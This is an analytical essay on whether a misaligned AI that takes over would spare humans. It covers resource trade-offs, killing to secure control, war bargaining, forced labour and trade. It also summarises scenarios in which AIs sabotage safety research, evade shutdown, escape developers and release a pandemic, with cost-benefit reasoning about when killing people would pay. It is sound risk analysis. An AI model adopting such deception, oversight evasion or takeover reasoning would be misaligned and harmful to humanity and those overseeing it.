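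A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that cared about people a billionth as much as it cared about everything else would not necessarily use a billionth of its resources to save them. Even if saving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy out of billions, the AI could do a great deal with that galaxy. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and doesn't care about variety, spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples.

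Suppose that an AI can reach 10¹⁰ galaxies and that sparing the Earth would cost it a billionth of them, which is 10 galaxies. Let G be the number of galaxies it ends up with, and let S be 1 if it spares the Earth and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with a linear goal might have the utility function

U = G + v × S

where v is the value it puts on the Earth, measured in galaxies. Sparing the Earth gives it 10¹⁰ − 10 + v, and taking the Earth gives it 10¹⁰. So it spares the Earth only if v is greater than 10.

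An agent for which each doubling of its resources is worth the same amount might instead have the utility function

U = ln G + w × S

If the AI's utility is the logarithm of the number of galaxies it holds, losing 10 out of 10¹⁰ lowers its utility by ln(10¹⁰) − ln(10¹⁰ − 10), which is almost exactly 10⁻⁹. It therefore spares the Earth if the weight w it gives to people is greater than one billionth. An agent that divides its resources in proportion to its concerns needs the same weight.

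If both agents could reach a thousand times as many galaxies, and sparing the Earth still meant giving up a billionth of them, the linear agent would have to value the Earth at more than 10,000 galaxies, while the other agent would still need a weight of only one billionth. The size of the universe therefore helps people only if the AI cares about the share of resources it gives up rather than the amount. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about people would need the Solar System to be large. He calculates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth but only two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Access to the whole Sun would matter enormously to an AI that cares about shares, but not at all to a linear AI, which has to give up the same 800 gigawatts either way.

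A linear agent would have to care about people more than one might expect before it delayed its expansion to spare them. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it much more utility than it would gain from the Solar System, so the reader expected it to slow its expansion to keep them alive. But the AI would lose just as much utility by missing out on eight million stars. On Ord's figures, at least 5,000 stars become unreachable every second, so this AI would wait for about half an hour at most. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at at least about one and a half stars.

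Greenblatt replied to the commenter that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of your resources, even after learning that you are extremely rich. If an AI wanted people to survive but wanted another galaxy more, he would say that it had a slight preference, which isn't enough. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would do nothing for people, who only happen to be using some of it. But he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

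This makes his argument valid, but partly by definition, because he counts concern as sufficient only if the AI would actually give up what sparing people requires. The remaining question is about psychology, and neither side has much evidence. The commenter thought that concern for a share of resources was common in humans and a bad fit for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be insensitive to scale the way people are, because that insensitivity would badly damage its general abilities.

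The second objection seems too strong. An AI can know how much a galaxy is worth and, without miscalculating, still refuse to kill eight billion people to get it, just as somebody can know the value of an inheritance and refuse to murder for it. The first objection is harder to answer, because a refusal to kill is only one of many attitudes that training might produce.

Large absolute numbers can also make sparing people look like a bigger sacrifice than it is. One commenter assumed that a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live comfortably, and calculated that an ideal computer made from that matter could perform 10³⁹ operations per second. All of today's computers would need about three billion years to do what it did in one second. But the matter for eight billion people would weigh about 6 × 10¹³ kg, or three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. The commenter concluded that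 people wouldn't survive except as uploads. That would follow for an AI that values each extra unit of matter equally, but not for one that judges a loss as a share of its total resources.

### Whether an AI would care about the people who exist

Christiano and Soares continued the argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 essay by Soares. Christiano said that people care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones. He meant that people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, not that people like how cows look. An AI that liked how cows look might prefer to replace them with better-looking objects.

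According to a comment in the same discussion, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on many accidents of our history. People needed to trade favours, couldn't keep track of favours and kinship explicitly, and understood one another through empathy. Aliens might have had a similar history, but it would be almost impossible for machine learning to repeat it. These accidents may well explain human kindness, but kindness could have other causes, and an AI trained on human writing doesn't have to reinvent it from nothing. Such an AI could still learn to describe kindness very well without becoming kind.

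Soares doubts that even human kindness would leave its beneficiaries alone. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a similar attitude would put us through a transformation that we might regard as death. Christiano replied that most people aren't like this, and that they would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated it.

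This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because part of it is about whether the AI would care about the people who actually exist. In a reply to Christiano under the earlier essay, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he doesn't count people as having survived if the AI replaces them with an improved version.

Another commenter in the later discussion expected an AI to lose any concern it initially had for existing people. Once the AI had thought its values through, it might see no reason to favour the minds that happened to exist in 2022 over better ones it could create. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about people too, and he didn't believe that people would abandon 99% of their kindness if they had long enough to think.

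Another commenter suggested that an AI with any trace of kindness would guide its own development to keep that kindness. That fits with Gallow's finding that agents tend to preserve their desires. But the first commenter thought the AI would judge each step of its development by its own standards, so changes that horrified us would seem perfectly reasonable to it. An AI could keep what it called kindness and still end up with something no person would call kind.

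People can also care about a creature's suffering without caring whether its species survives. One commenter hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their wealth to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. This suggests that an AI with the same kind of concern for us might do nothing to help humanity survive. It doesn't show that the AI would exterminate us, because someone can be content for chickens to die out without being willing to kill them.

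### What slight concern would buy

An AI that cared slightly about people, but not about the planet, would have a reason to choose shelters or uploads, because both take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. If it was willing to use a trillionth of its resources but not a billionth, it might be able to save people only as uploads.

Any other slight preference about the Earth would take just as few resources to satisfy, so if a slight wish to save people can determine what happens to them, a slight wish for something that would kill them can too. The commenter who gave the example of the peaches pointed out that an AI might want to fill the planet with intelligent life, make it as law-abiding as possible, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Christiano suggested that an AI might specifically want to turn the Earth into a giant datacentre.

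Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep people alive with a small share of its resources, even while doing something that destroyed the Earth. That is true, but it makes planetary conversion more likely. An AI would have ample resources to save people and build its datacentre, but there is only one Earth, so the simplest way to do both would be to move the people. The AI would preserve the environment only if it wanted that more than anything else it could do with the planet, or if it respected people's wish to stay where they were.

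Some slight preferences in an AI would be worse for people than death. A commenter in the discussion with Soares asked why an AI with a trace of respect for weaker creatures wouldn't also have a trace of pleasure in power or in watching its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences that conflict with ours, and claimed only that it probably wouldn't be so indifferent that it used people for their atoms. If he is right that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, death by indifference is less likely, but that doesn't show that people would be treated well.

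Suppose, for illustration, that 100 AIs have taken over and that all of them could use the Earth's resources. Forty are indifferent to people, 30 slightly prefer that humans survive but wouldn't give up 10 galaxies for it, and 30 would give up the resources needed to keep people alive. If half of those last 30 preserve the Earth and the other half move people into shelters and convert the planet, people die out in 70 cases and the planet is converted in 85. Slight concern can therefore reduce the risk of extinction by much more than it reduces the risk of conversion.

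### When an AI would care but not pay

Greenblatt gives several reasons why slight concern might not be enough, one of which is that an AI might be impatient. If it discounted the future by 7% a year, it would lose about 0.6% of what it cares about by waiting a month. That is 350 million times the share of cosmic resources it would lose through the same delay. He thinks slight concern starts to fail when the AI loses much more than one part in a million of what it cares about from a month's delay, which is a discount rate of only about 0.001% a year. An impatient AI hardly cares about distant galaxies, so the Earth and the rest of the Solar System may make up most of what it values.

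Impatient AIs are probably less common among those that take over than among misaligned AIs in general, because they have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and, as Greenblatt adds, would be more willing to make a deal with people. They might still attempt a takeover if it were quick and easy.

An AI might also never get around to saving people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these are unlike their other work, because organising anything takes more effort than the priority is worth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for a meeting to decide how to spend it. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better than people, and that neglect is possible but unlikely.

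A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about us. If more than a billion of them each required a billionth of its resources, it couldn't satisfy them all. Sparing people could be one of the first things it dropped, because most of the others wouldn't require it to delay its whole expansion. Competition with other AIs could also increase the sacrifice, since an AI that paused to protect people might lose its share of everything to one that didn't.

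### Telling the kinds of concern apart

Greenblatt's distinction between slight caring and slight preference suggests an experiment. Researchers could give an AI agent budgets of very different sizes and each time offer to protect some minor interest for 0.1% of the budget. An agent that thinks in absolute amounts would pay only until the price passed a fixed limit, while one that thinks in shares would pay every time. The researchers could also offer to replace the creatures it was protecting with others it preferred, and see whether it asked the creatures first.

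It would be hard to draw conclusions about a takeover from the results. A share of 0.1% is a million times larger than a billionth, and no experiment could reliably detect a weight of one billionth in an agent that sometimes makes careless choices. The agent might also realise that it was being tested.

An AI's choices in response to quick questions may be a poor guide to what it does over a long project. The commenter with the peaches pointed out that a plan with many steps gives an AI many chances to drop a minor concern in favour of something it wants more. If it had a 10% chance of dropping the concern at each of 50 steps, the concern would survive only about 0.5% of the time. So researchers would learn more from long tasks in which protecting somebody is a constant small nuisance.

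The hardest thing to test is whether the concern would survive once the AI had thought its values through. Researchers could let an AI rewrite its own instructions, or train a successor, many times and check whether it still protected the same minor interests afterwards. The results would support Soares if those interests shrank with each revision or turned into concern for some idealised replacement, and Christiano if the AI worked to preserve them even when they were inconvenient.

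## Killing people in order to win or keep control

An AI that cared slightly about people might slow its factories down for them, but it would be much less likely to risk losing power for them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt distinguishes deaths in a takeover from deaths caused by industrial expansion, and he doubts that a very small motive to keep people alive would prevent many deaths of the first kind.

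Keeping people alive during an industrial expansion might reduce an AI's resources by a billionth. If leaving people free gave them a 1% chance of overthrowing the AI and taking everything it had, the expected loss would be ten million times as large. An AI that cared enough about people to spare them during the expansion could therefore still kill them to remove the risk of being overthrown.

### The threat of a second superintelligence

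People could resist an AI directly by cutting off its electricity, destroying its computers or refusing to work for it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares is more concerned that people who have just made one superintelligence could make another to rival it, even if they couldn't rival it themselves. He thinks the AI could more easily kill everyone than build infrastructure to withstand whatever AI people made next, or monitor everyone while they tried to evade the monitoring.

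Soares's argument applies even to AIs that don't want unlimited resources and would otherwise leave most of the planet alone. The AI that wanted a statue to stand for a million years, for example, would have good reason to fear a rival that wanted to use the marble for something else.

But an AI in control would have options other than killing people. Building another advanced AI takes chips and electricity, so it could prevent this by confiscating the datacentres and closing the chip factories, while letting people keep their farms. Datacentres are also much easier to find than conspiracies. This approach would stop working if people learned to build a dangerous AI with very little hardware, because the AI in control would then need to watch people as well as chips. An AI planning for millions of years would have to take that possibility seriously.

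Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies risks from AI, argued in the comments on Soares's essay that even close supervision would take few resources. Several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with the person's body. They could also look after the place where the person lived and control its technology.

Supervising everyone would plausibly take only a small share of the power available to an efficient AI with a large economy, but this is less likely for an AI that has only just taken over. A human body runs on about 100 watts and a brain on about 20, so five supervisors as efficient as brains would use as much power as the person they watched. But if each supervisor needed a kilowatt, roughly what a high-end AI chip uses today, one for each of eight billion people would need 8 × 10¹² watts in total, which is most of the power that humanity generated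 in 2000. If power generation doubled ten times from its 2000 level, the same supervisors would use less than a thousandth of the new total.

### Waiting instead of fighting

An AI that killed large numbers of people before it had won would give people who otherwise disagree a reason to unite against it while they could still bomb its datacentres. An AI that people trust can often gain more by waiting.

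In AI 2027, the misaligned AI, Agent-4, doesn't try to escape from its datacentre. As long as it seems loyal, the company that built it will give it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor. Agent-4 gives the successor a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gaining power and resources and eliminating potential threats.

Waiting is also risky for a misaligned AI. In the story, a weaker AI that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into sabotaging the work. A committee of officials and executives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two members had switched their votes, Agent-4 might have been shut down while it waited.

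### How much stronger the AI is

Whether killing people would help an AI depends mostly on how much more powerful it is than humanity. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano wrote that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and carry out some of its threats. For a very powerful AI, killing would make almost no difference. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

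Let s be the chance that an AI gains or keeps power if it spares people, and k the chance if it tries to kill them. Let w be the value it puts on their survival, as a fraction of the value it puts on power. If we ignore what would happen to people after the AI lost, killing them is worthwhile for it only if

k − s > w

The first two rows of this table are invented, and the third uses Christiano's one in a billion:

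| The AI's position | s | k | k − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, and easy to shut down | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Able to win, but not secure | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dominant | 0.999999999 | at most 1 | at most 10⁻⁹ |

The weakest AI does best by behaving well. A dominant AI gains so little by killing people that even a slight concern for them would stop it. The danger is greatest from an AI of intermediate power, which would spare people only if it valued their lives at least a fifth as much as everything it wanted.

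The first AI able to take over could well be in that middle position. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with only human-level abilities could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that an AI can copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood.

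An AI in the middle position could still wait until it was dominant, but if it expected its developers to switch it off next month and replace it with a newer model, it might try to take over now. A failed attempt might still kill a great many people, and Greenblatt counts failed attempts among the likely causes of death.

### The comparison with coups

People have often seized power without killing many others. The Thai army removed an elected government in 2006 without bloodshed. In 1974 a group of Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in a day, and the few people who died were shot by the old regime's secret police. Coups can succeed with little violence because most soldiers and officials want to end up on the winning side, so resistance collapses once they believe that the plotters have won. An AI that already ran a country's communications and advised its generals would be very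 well placed to convince them of this.

Other seizures of power have been far bloodier. After a failed coup in Indonesia in 1965, the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of supposed communists as they consolidated power. Most of those deaths came after the struggle for the capital was over, so a takeover that begins peacefully might later turn violent.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that coup leaders need the people they rule. A general who killed the whole population would have no taxpayers, no soldiers and soon no one to supply food. An AI with enough robots could do without people. Bloodless coups are therefore decent evidence that an AI could take control without mass killing, but not much evidence about whether it would spare people afterwards.

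Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that killing a population is easy for anyone who controls it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have billions of years to do it. That is a good reply to the view that extinction would be too difficult. But having plenty of time wouldn't give the AI a motive, and if it became more secure every year, it would have less and less reason to kill people for its own safety.

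Coups suggest a narrower kind of killing, because new rulers usually go after their rivals. An AI's rivals would be the researchers and engineers who could build another one. If there were a million of them, they would be one in 8,000 people worldwide. Killing or imprisoning them would be an atrocity, but far from extinction. It also wouldn't protect the AI for long, because other people could learn the same skills, so the AI would still have to control the chips.

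### Why people and AIs might fail to make a deal

Most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys some of what both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses political scientists' bargaining model of war to consider whether this would keep the peace between people and AIs.

Suppose an AI and people are dividing resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than 0.4. Such a split always exists if they agree about p and trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein doubts that they would do either.

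People and an AI might disagree about p because nobody has fought such a war, and an AI's exam results are weak evidence of how well it would fight one. They may also analyse the same evidence differently, and both have reasons to bluff. Many people might feel certain of winning because they assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. In the example, those people would refuse any deal worth less than 0.8 to them. An AI that gave itself only a 30% chance of winning would want at least 0.24. The two demands add up to 1.04, so no deal can satisfy both, and the AI would fight a war it expected to lose.

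The second difficulty is that AIs are getting stronger, so people can't trust an AI to keep a bargain once it is stronger. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war this year would take both pots, less the 20% that the war destroys. People have a 90% chance of winning now but only 10% next year, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot this year and 0.28 next year, because the AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war and wouldn't accept less. That totals 1.28, so people do better by attacking now, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first.

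An AI could also respond by hiding how fast it was improving. People would then see no reason to attack, which would make war less likely but a takeover more likely. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off switch, which would weaken an AI, and a right to improve itself, which would strengthen it.

The rival-AI problem can be described the same way. Even if every government surrendered and promised never to build another superintelligence, none could guarantee that all its citizens would obey forever. People could make the promise more believable by giving up their chip factories. An AI that could check that they had done so, or that had the resources to run Shulman's police, wouldn't have to rely on the promise.

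Goldstein also explains why such a war might be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can often expect restraint from each other because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AIs may have neither, and a biological weapon wouldn't infect them. Their datacentres may also be inside human cities, so people could struggle to attack them without killing other humans. One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

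All of this applies only to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. Goldstein says that the model doesn't cover a much stronger AI, just as it doesn't cover people who step on anthills. A commenter on his LessWrong post about the paper thought that AI doom would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. A dominant AI would not need a deal, but it would also have little need to kill people for its own security, so the breakdown of bargaining is less alarming than it sounds.

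### Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI might want to kill everyone but be unable to do it. Michael Vermeer led a study of this question at the think tank RAND and described its findings in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible.

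They concluded that nuclear war would be catastrophic but probably wouldn't kill everyone. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but deliberate warming with much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. They concluded that none of these could cause extinction by accident.

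The RAND team also thought that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, control the physical systems needed to carry it out, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. An AI that had already taken over would control those systems, would no longer need secrecy, and would probably have robots to maintain its machines. So RAND's findings are reassuring about an AI that tries to exterminate people in order to take control, but much less so about one that already has control and wants to exterminate them.

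An AI also wouldn't normally need to kill everyone to be secure. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that even a few thousand might eventually revive the species. But survivors scattered across islands and mountains couldn't run a chip factory, so they would be no danger to the AI for generations. Fear of a rival could therefore lead an AI to destroy civilisation and then ignore whoever was left. It would kill the survivors too only if that took very little effort or if it was planning far enough ahead to worry about their descendants.

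### Two stories that put the killing in different places

In AI 2027, the mass killing comes only after the AI has secured control and a robot workforce. According to the scenario's chapter on 2030, the AI expands around people for about three months, then kills them because they have become too much of an impediment.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a different story. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and spends months quietly gathering money and influence. Other AIs then become the main threat to it. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories, so it engineers a pandemic to weaken human control without destroying the infrastructure it still depends on. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead, including a disproportionate number of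 AI researchers, and nobody objects any longer to AIs and robots taking over the work of the dead. Sable becomes superintelligent and converts the planet only after this.

| | AI 2027 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Control, expansion, killing, more expansion | Killing, control, expansion, more killing |
| Reason for the first mass deaths | People are in the way of industry | People might build a rival AI |
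| The AI's strength at that point | Dominant | Still dependent on human workers |
| How the last people die | Drones hunt them down | The AI kills them, or heat or lack of sunlight does |

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, that their scenario isn't a prediction. They warn that every detail they choose makes a story less likely, but they think many different paths lead to the same end.

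These stories would end differently, though, if their AIs had no use for a planet full of factories. The AI in AI 2027 would lose its stated reason for killing anyone. Sable would still want to stop the military laboratories and would still release the disease. It might keep killing until no one left could threaten it, or until everyone was dead, and then let forests grow back over the cities.

If an AI killed everyone to win or keep control but didn't consume the Earth, those deaths would count as part of the control scenario. Someone who becomes more worried that an AI would kill people to protect itself should raise their estimate of extinction, but that worry alone gives them no reason to think the AI would consume the Earth.

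## Reasons to keep people without caring about them

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because they were useful. They could work for it, trade with it or teach it something, or somebody else might pay it to look after them. Some of these reasons would stop applying within years, and others would apply only to a few people or to copies of their brains.

### Human labour

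If an AI took over a world with today's robots, it couldn't run the economy without people. It would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people still drive the mining trucks, repair the power lines and maintain the machines in chip factories. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose the hardware it ran on.

How long a misaligned AI would need people depends mainly on how fast factories could make robots. Running the essential mines, power stations and factories might take 50 million robots, though that number is a guess. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, the total would reach 50 million in a little under seven years if production kept doubling every six months. If it doubled only every three years, like robot production in general, it would take about 29 years. Needing ten times as many robots would add less than two years to the faster schedule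 and ten years to the slower one, so the number needed matters less than the rate of growth. The robots would also have to become good enough to do the jobs.

An AI in control could speed this up by directing human workers to build robots. That would be the most valuable work people could do for the AI in the years when it needed them most, and it would make them unnecessary.

During those years, the AI would have a reason to keep workers cooperative. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention keeping human allies through a transitional period as a reason to kill fewer people. This would protect more than the workers, because a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, whose employees need farmers, doctors and schools. But the AI could still let a region starve if it supplied nothing important, since that wouldn't reduce chip production.

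### Whether forced labour could beat machines

An AI would have no lasting use for human muscles. A fit person can sustain about 75 watts of physical work for eight hours, which averages 25 watts over a day. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar collectors on that land would supply 80,000 watts of electricity at the 40 watts per square metre used earlier, more than 3,000 times the person's average output.

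Human manual labor could stay useful for longer. A robot that costs $20,000, works 20 hours a day for five years and uses five cents' worth of electricity an hour would cost about $0.60 an hour. A captive worker might need $4 a day for food, shelter and medicine, plus $2.40 of electricity for an AI supervisor that runs on a kilowatt. Over a 12-hour working day, that is about $0.53 an hour, slightly less than the robot. If the robot's price halved, it would cost about $0.32 an hour, making it cheaper than the captive.

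These prices are invented, but they show that forced labour would make economic sense after a takeover but before robots became cheap. The comparison also makes forced labour look better than it would be. Captives can sabotage delicate machinery, and an AI that wanted a permanent workforce would have to feed children for years before they could work, while a robot factory could expand much faster.

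So an AI could plausibly rely on an economy of human slaves during a takeover, but it would be unlikely to do so permanently. Once the captives cost more than they produced, the AI would have no economic reason to keep them captive or alive.

### Trade with a much stronger partner

Hall argues in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, that AIs would gain from trading with people even if the AIs were much more productive. He relies on the law of comparative advantage, which explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything.

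In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You both work eight hours. On your own, you could make eight doohickeys in two hours and 48 widgets in the other six. But if you make only widgets and Joe makes only doohickeys, you can give him 12 of your 64 widgets for his eight doohickeys. You then have eight doohickeys and 52 widgets, four more widgets than you would have made on your own. Joe has 12 widgets instead of the eight he could have made himself.

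Trade works because you have to give up two widgets to make a doohickey, while Joe gives up only one. You both gain if he trades you doohickeys at any rate between one and two widgets each.

Now put an AI in your place. It can copy itself, so it has plenty of labour and is short of workshops. In Joe's workshop, a copy of the AI could produce as much as the AI does in its own:

| Arrangement | What the AI has each day | What Joe has each day |
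|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 48 widgets, 8 doohickeys | 8 widgets |
| Trade | 52 widgets, 8 doohickeys | 12 widgets |
| The AI rents Joe's workshop for 13 widgets | 99 widgets, 8 doohickeys | 13 widgets |
| The AI takes Joe's workshop | 112 widgets, 8 doohickeys | Nothing |

The AI gains four widgets a day by trading and 64 by taking the workshop. The law of comparative advantage is still true, but it compares trade only with no trade, not with robbery. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade only while it can't gain more by force.

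Joe stands for humanity here, and his workshop for the Earth's land and sunlight. He would do best by renting out the workshop and giving up work. The AI would pay him if keeping him out by force took more than 13 widgets a day, which it might before a takeover. After a takeover, his skill at making doohickeys would be irrelevant, and only the AI's respect for property would protect him.

Joe could also starve without being robbed. The AI would never pay more than two widgets for a doohickey, because it could make its own for two, so Joe can't earn more than 16 widgets a day. If his food cost 17 widgets a day, he couldn't live on his earnings, even though the AI would still gain by trading with him. Food would probably become more expensive if farmland had more valuable uses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention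 of the car. Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in something, but that work wasn't worth the price of their hay.

### Whether cooperation makes AIs ethical

Hall also argues that most of the wealth in a prosperous society is impossible to steal. He cites a World Bank survey that put wealth in high-income countries at about $439,000 per person. Natural resources made up 2% of this, and factories, roads and other produced capital made up 17%. The rest was intangible, split roughly evenly between people's education and skills and the value of their institutions. He concludes that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this.

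The argument is a good one against one human country plundering another, since a conqueror who killed the population would destroy four-fifths of the wealth. An AI would lose much less, because it would have its own skills and little use for institutions that give people opportunities. The land and the factories might be enough for it.

Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, goes further than Hall. He calls ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a state that intelligent agents tend towards from many starting points. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary, he argues that cooperation and trade, like resources, are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical.

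Cooperation is useful, but usually because the other party can refuse to cooperate next time. Hall cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's experiments, in which cooperators prospered when agents could recognise one another. People who had lost all their power could recognise an AI that had cheated them, but they couldn't do much about it. Hall acknowledges that large differences in ability could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. He also accepts that two agents with different goals would each rather control a resource that both could use. Waser's argument is therefore better evidence that an AI would behave well while it had equals than that it would treat people well after it had won.

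### Ants, cows and getting out of the way

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants have plenty to offer, and that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls and keep other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day and would work for about $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, they could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

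An AI could talk to people, so the comparison with ants fails in an important way. But Grace also notes that ants can do many things we can't, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. She expects people to remain useful to AI in a range of niches for a while, then become less useful to it than ants could be to us.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is partly a reply to her, Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that worked without pay. He compares us to cows, which people keep partly because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful. The number of cows might collapse if cultured meat became good enough. Human bodies contain so little matter that the AI would probably be more interested in the land and energy that keep a person alive,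 which could support a machine instead.

Even people with no useful skills could offer to get out of an AI's way. Grace points out that we would already gain from trading with ants if we could offer them a plate of honey to leave the house. An AI might similarly prefer telling people to move to fighting them. It would then have a reason to spare those who left when told, but it could still displace or confine them, and the reason would last only until it wanted the place it had sent them to.

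### What an AI could learn from people

In the comment on Soares's essay where he discussed AI police, Carl Shulman complained that Soares had left out the scientific value of people. Humans are the only species we know of that has built a technological civilisation. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations might study us to learn how evolved minds bargain, form alliances and fight. If a large share of cosmic resources depended on those meetings, the knowledge could be worth far more to the AI than the Earth.

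The AI wouldn't need eight billion people to learn what it wanted to know about them. A random sample of a million is enough to estimate how common any trait is with a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points. Most of the information might also survive in storage. If a brain scan took up a petabyte and the AI stored scans in DNA at about 200 petabytes per gram, scans of everyone alive would weigh about 40 tonnes.

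Scans don't show how a free society changes over centuries, though. An AI could learn that by leaving people alone on the Earth and watching them. Confining them would mostly teach it how people behave in captivity. This is one of the few selfish reasons an AI could have to leave people free. But the real society would be a single slow experiment, and once the AI could simulate whole societies accurately, it could run thousands of histories in the time the real one took to produce a generation. It might also want to see how people responded to famine or war, and have no reason not to cause one.

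### Payment from aliens

Aliens might buy people from an AI, out of kindness or curiosity. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save our brain-states and sell them to aliens. He doesn't rule out that people end up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, but he doesn't think that people who ask why an AI would kill them have this in mind.

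The payment would take a long time to arrive. Any aliens who are expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, they would already have reached the Earth. Even if they and the AI travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take at least 50 million years to meet. An AI that discounted the future by just 0.00001% a year would value the payment at less than 1% of its face value.

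A patient AI would still have to decide what to keep until then. Over 50 million years, a living population would occupy land and evolve a great deal, while a well-made archive would take up little room and stay the same. Aliens who wanted information would be satisfied with the archive. Even kind aliens might be, if they could revive the people in it. The AI would have a reason to preserve living people only if it expected aliens to care about unbroken physical survival and to offer more in exchange for it.

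Nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would want. Some might trade for copies of people to mistreat them. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that somebody might harm people as a threat, and he thinks the results would probably be worse than death.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

An AI could expect a reward much sooner if it thought its world might be a simulation whose creators were watching how it treated people. Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson and turns it into a detailed proposal.

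A civilisation like ours might build a superintelligence that shares its values and then settle a large part of the universe. It could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, wait in each one for a misaligned AI to take over, and watch what that AI does.

The AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and changes its own code so that it and its successors will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

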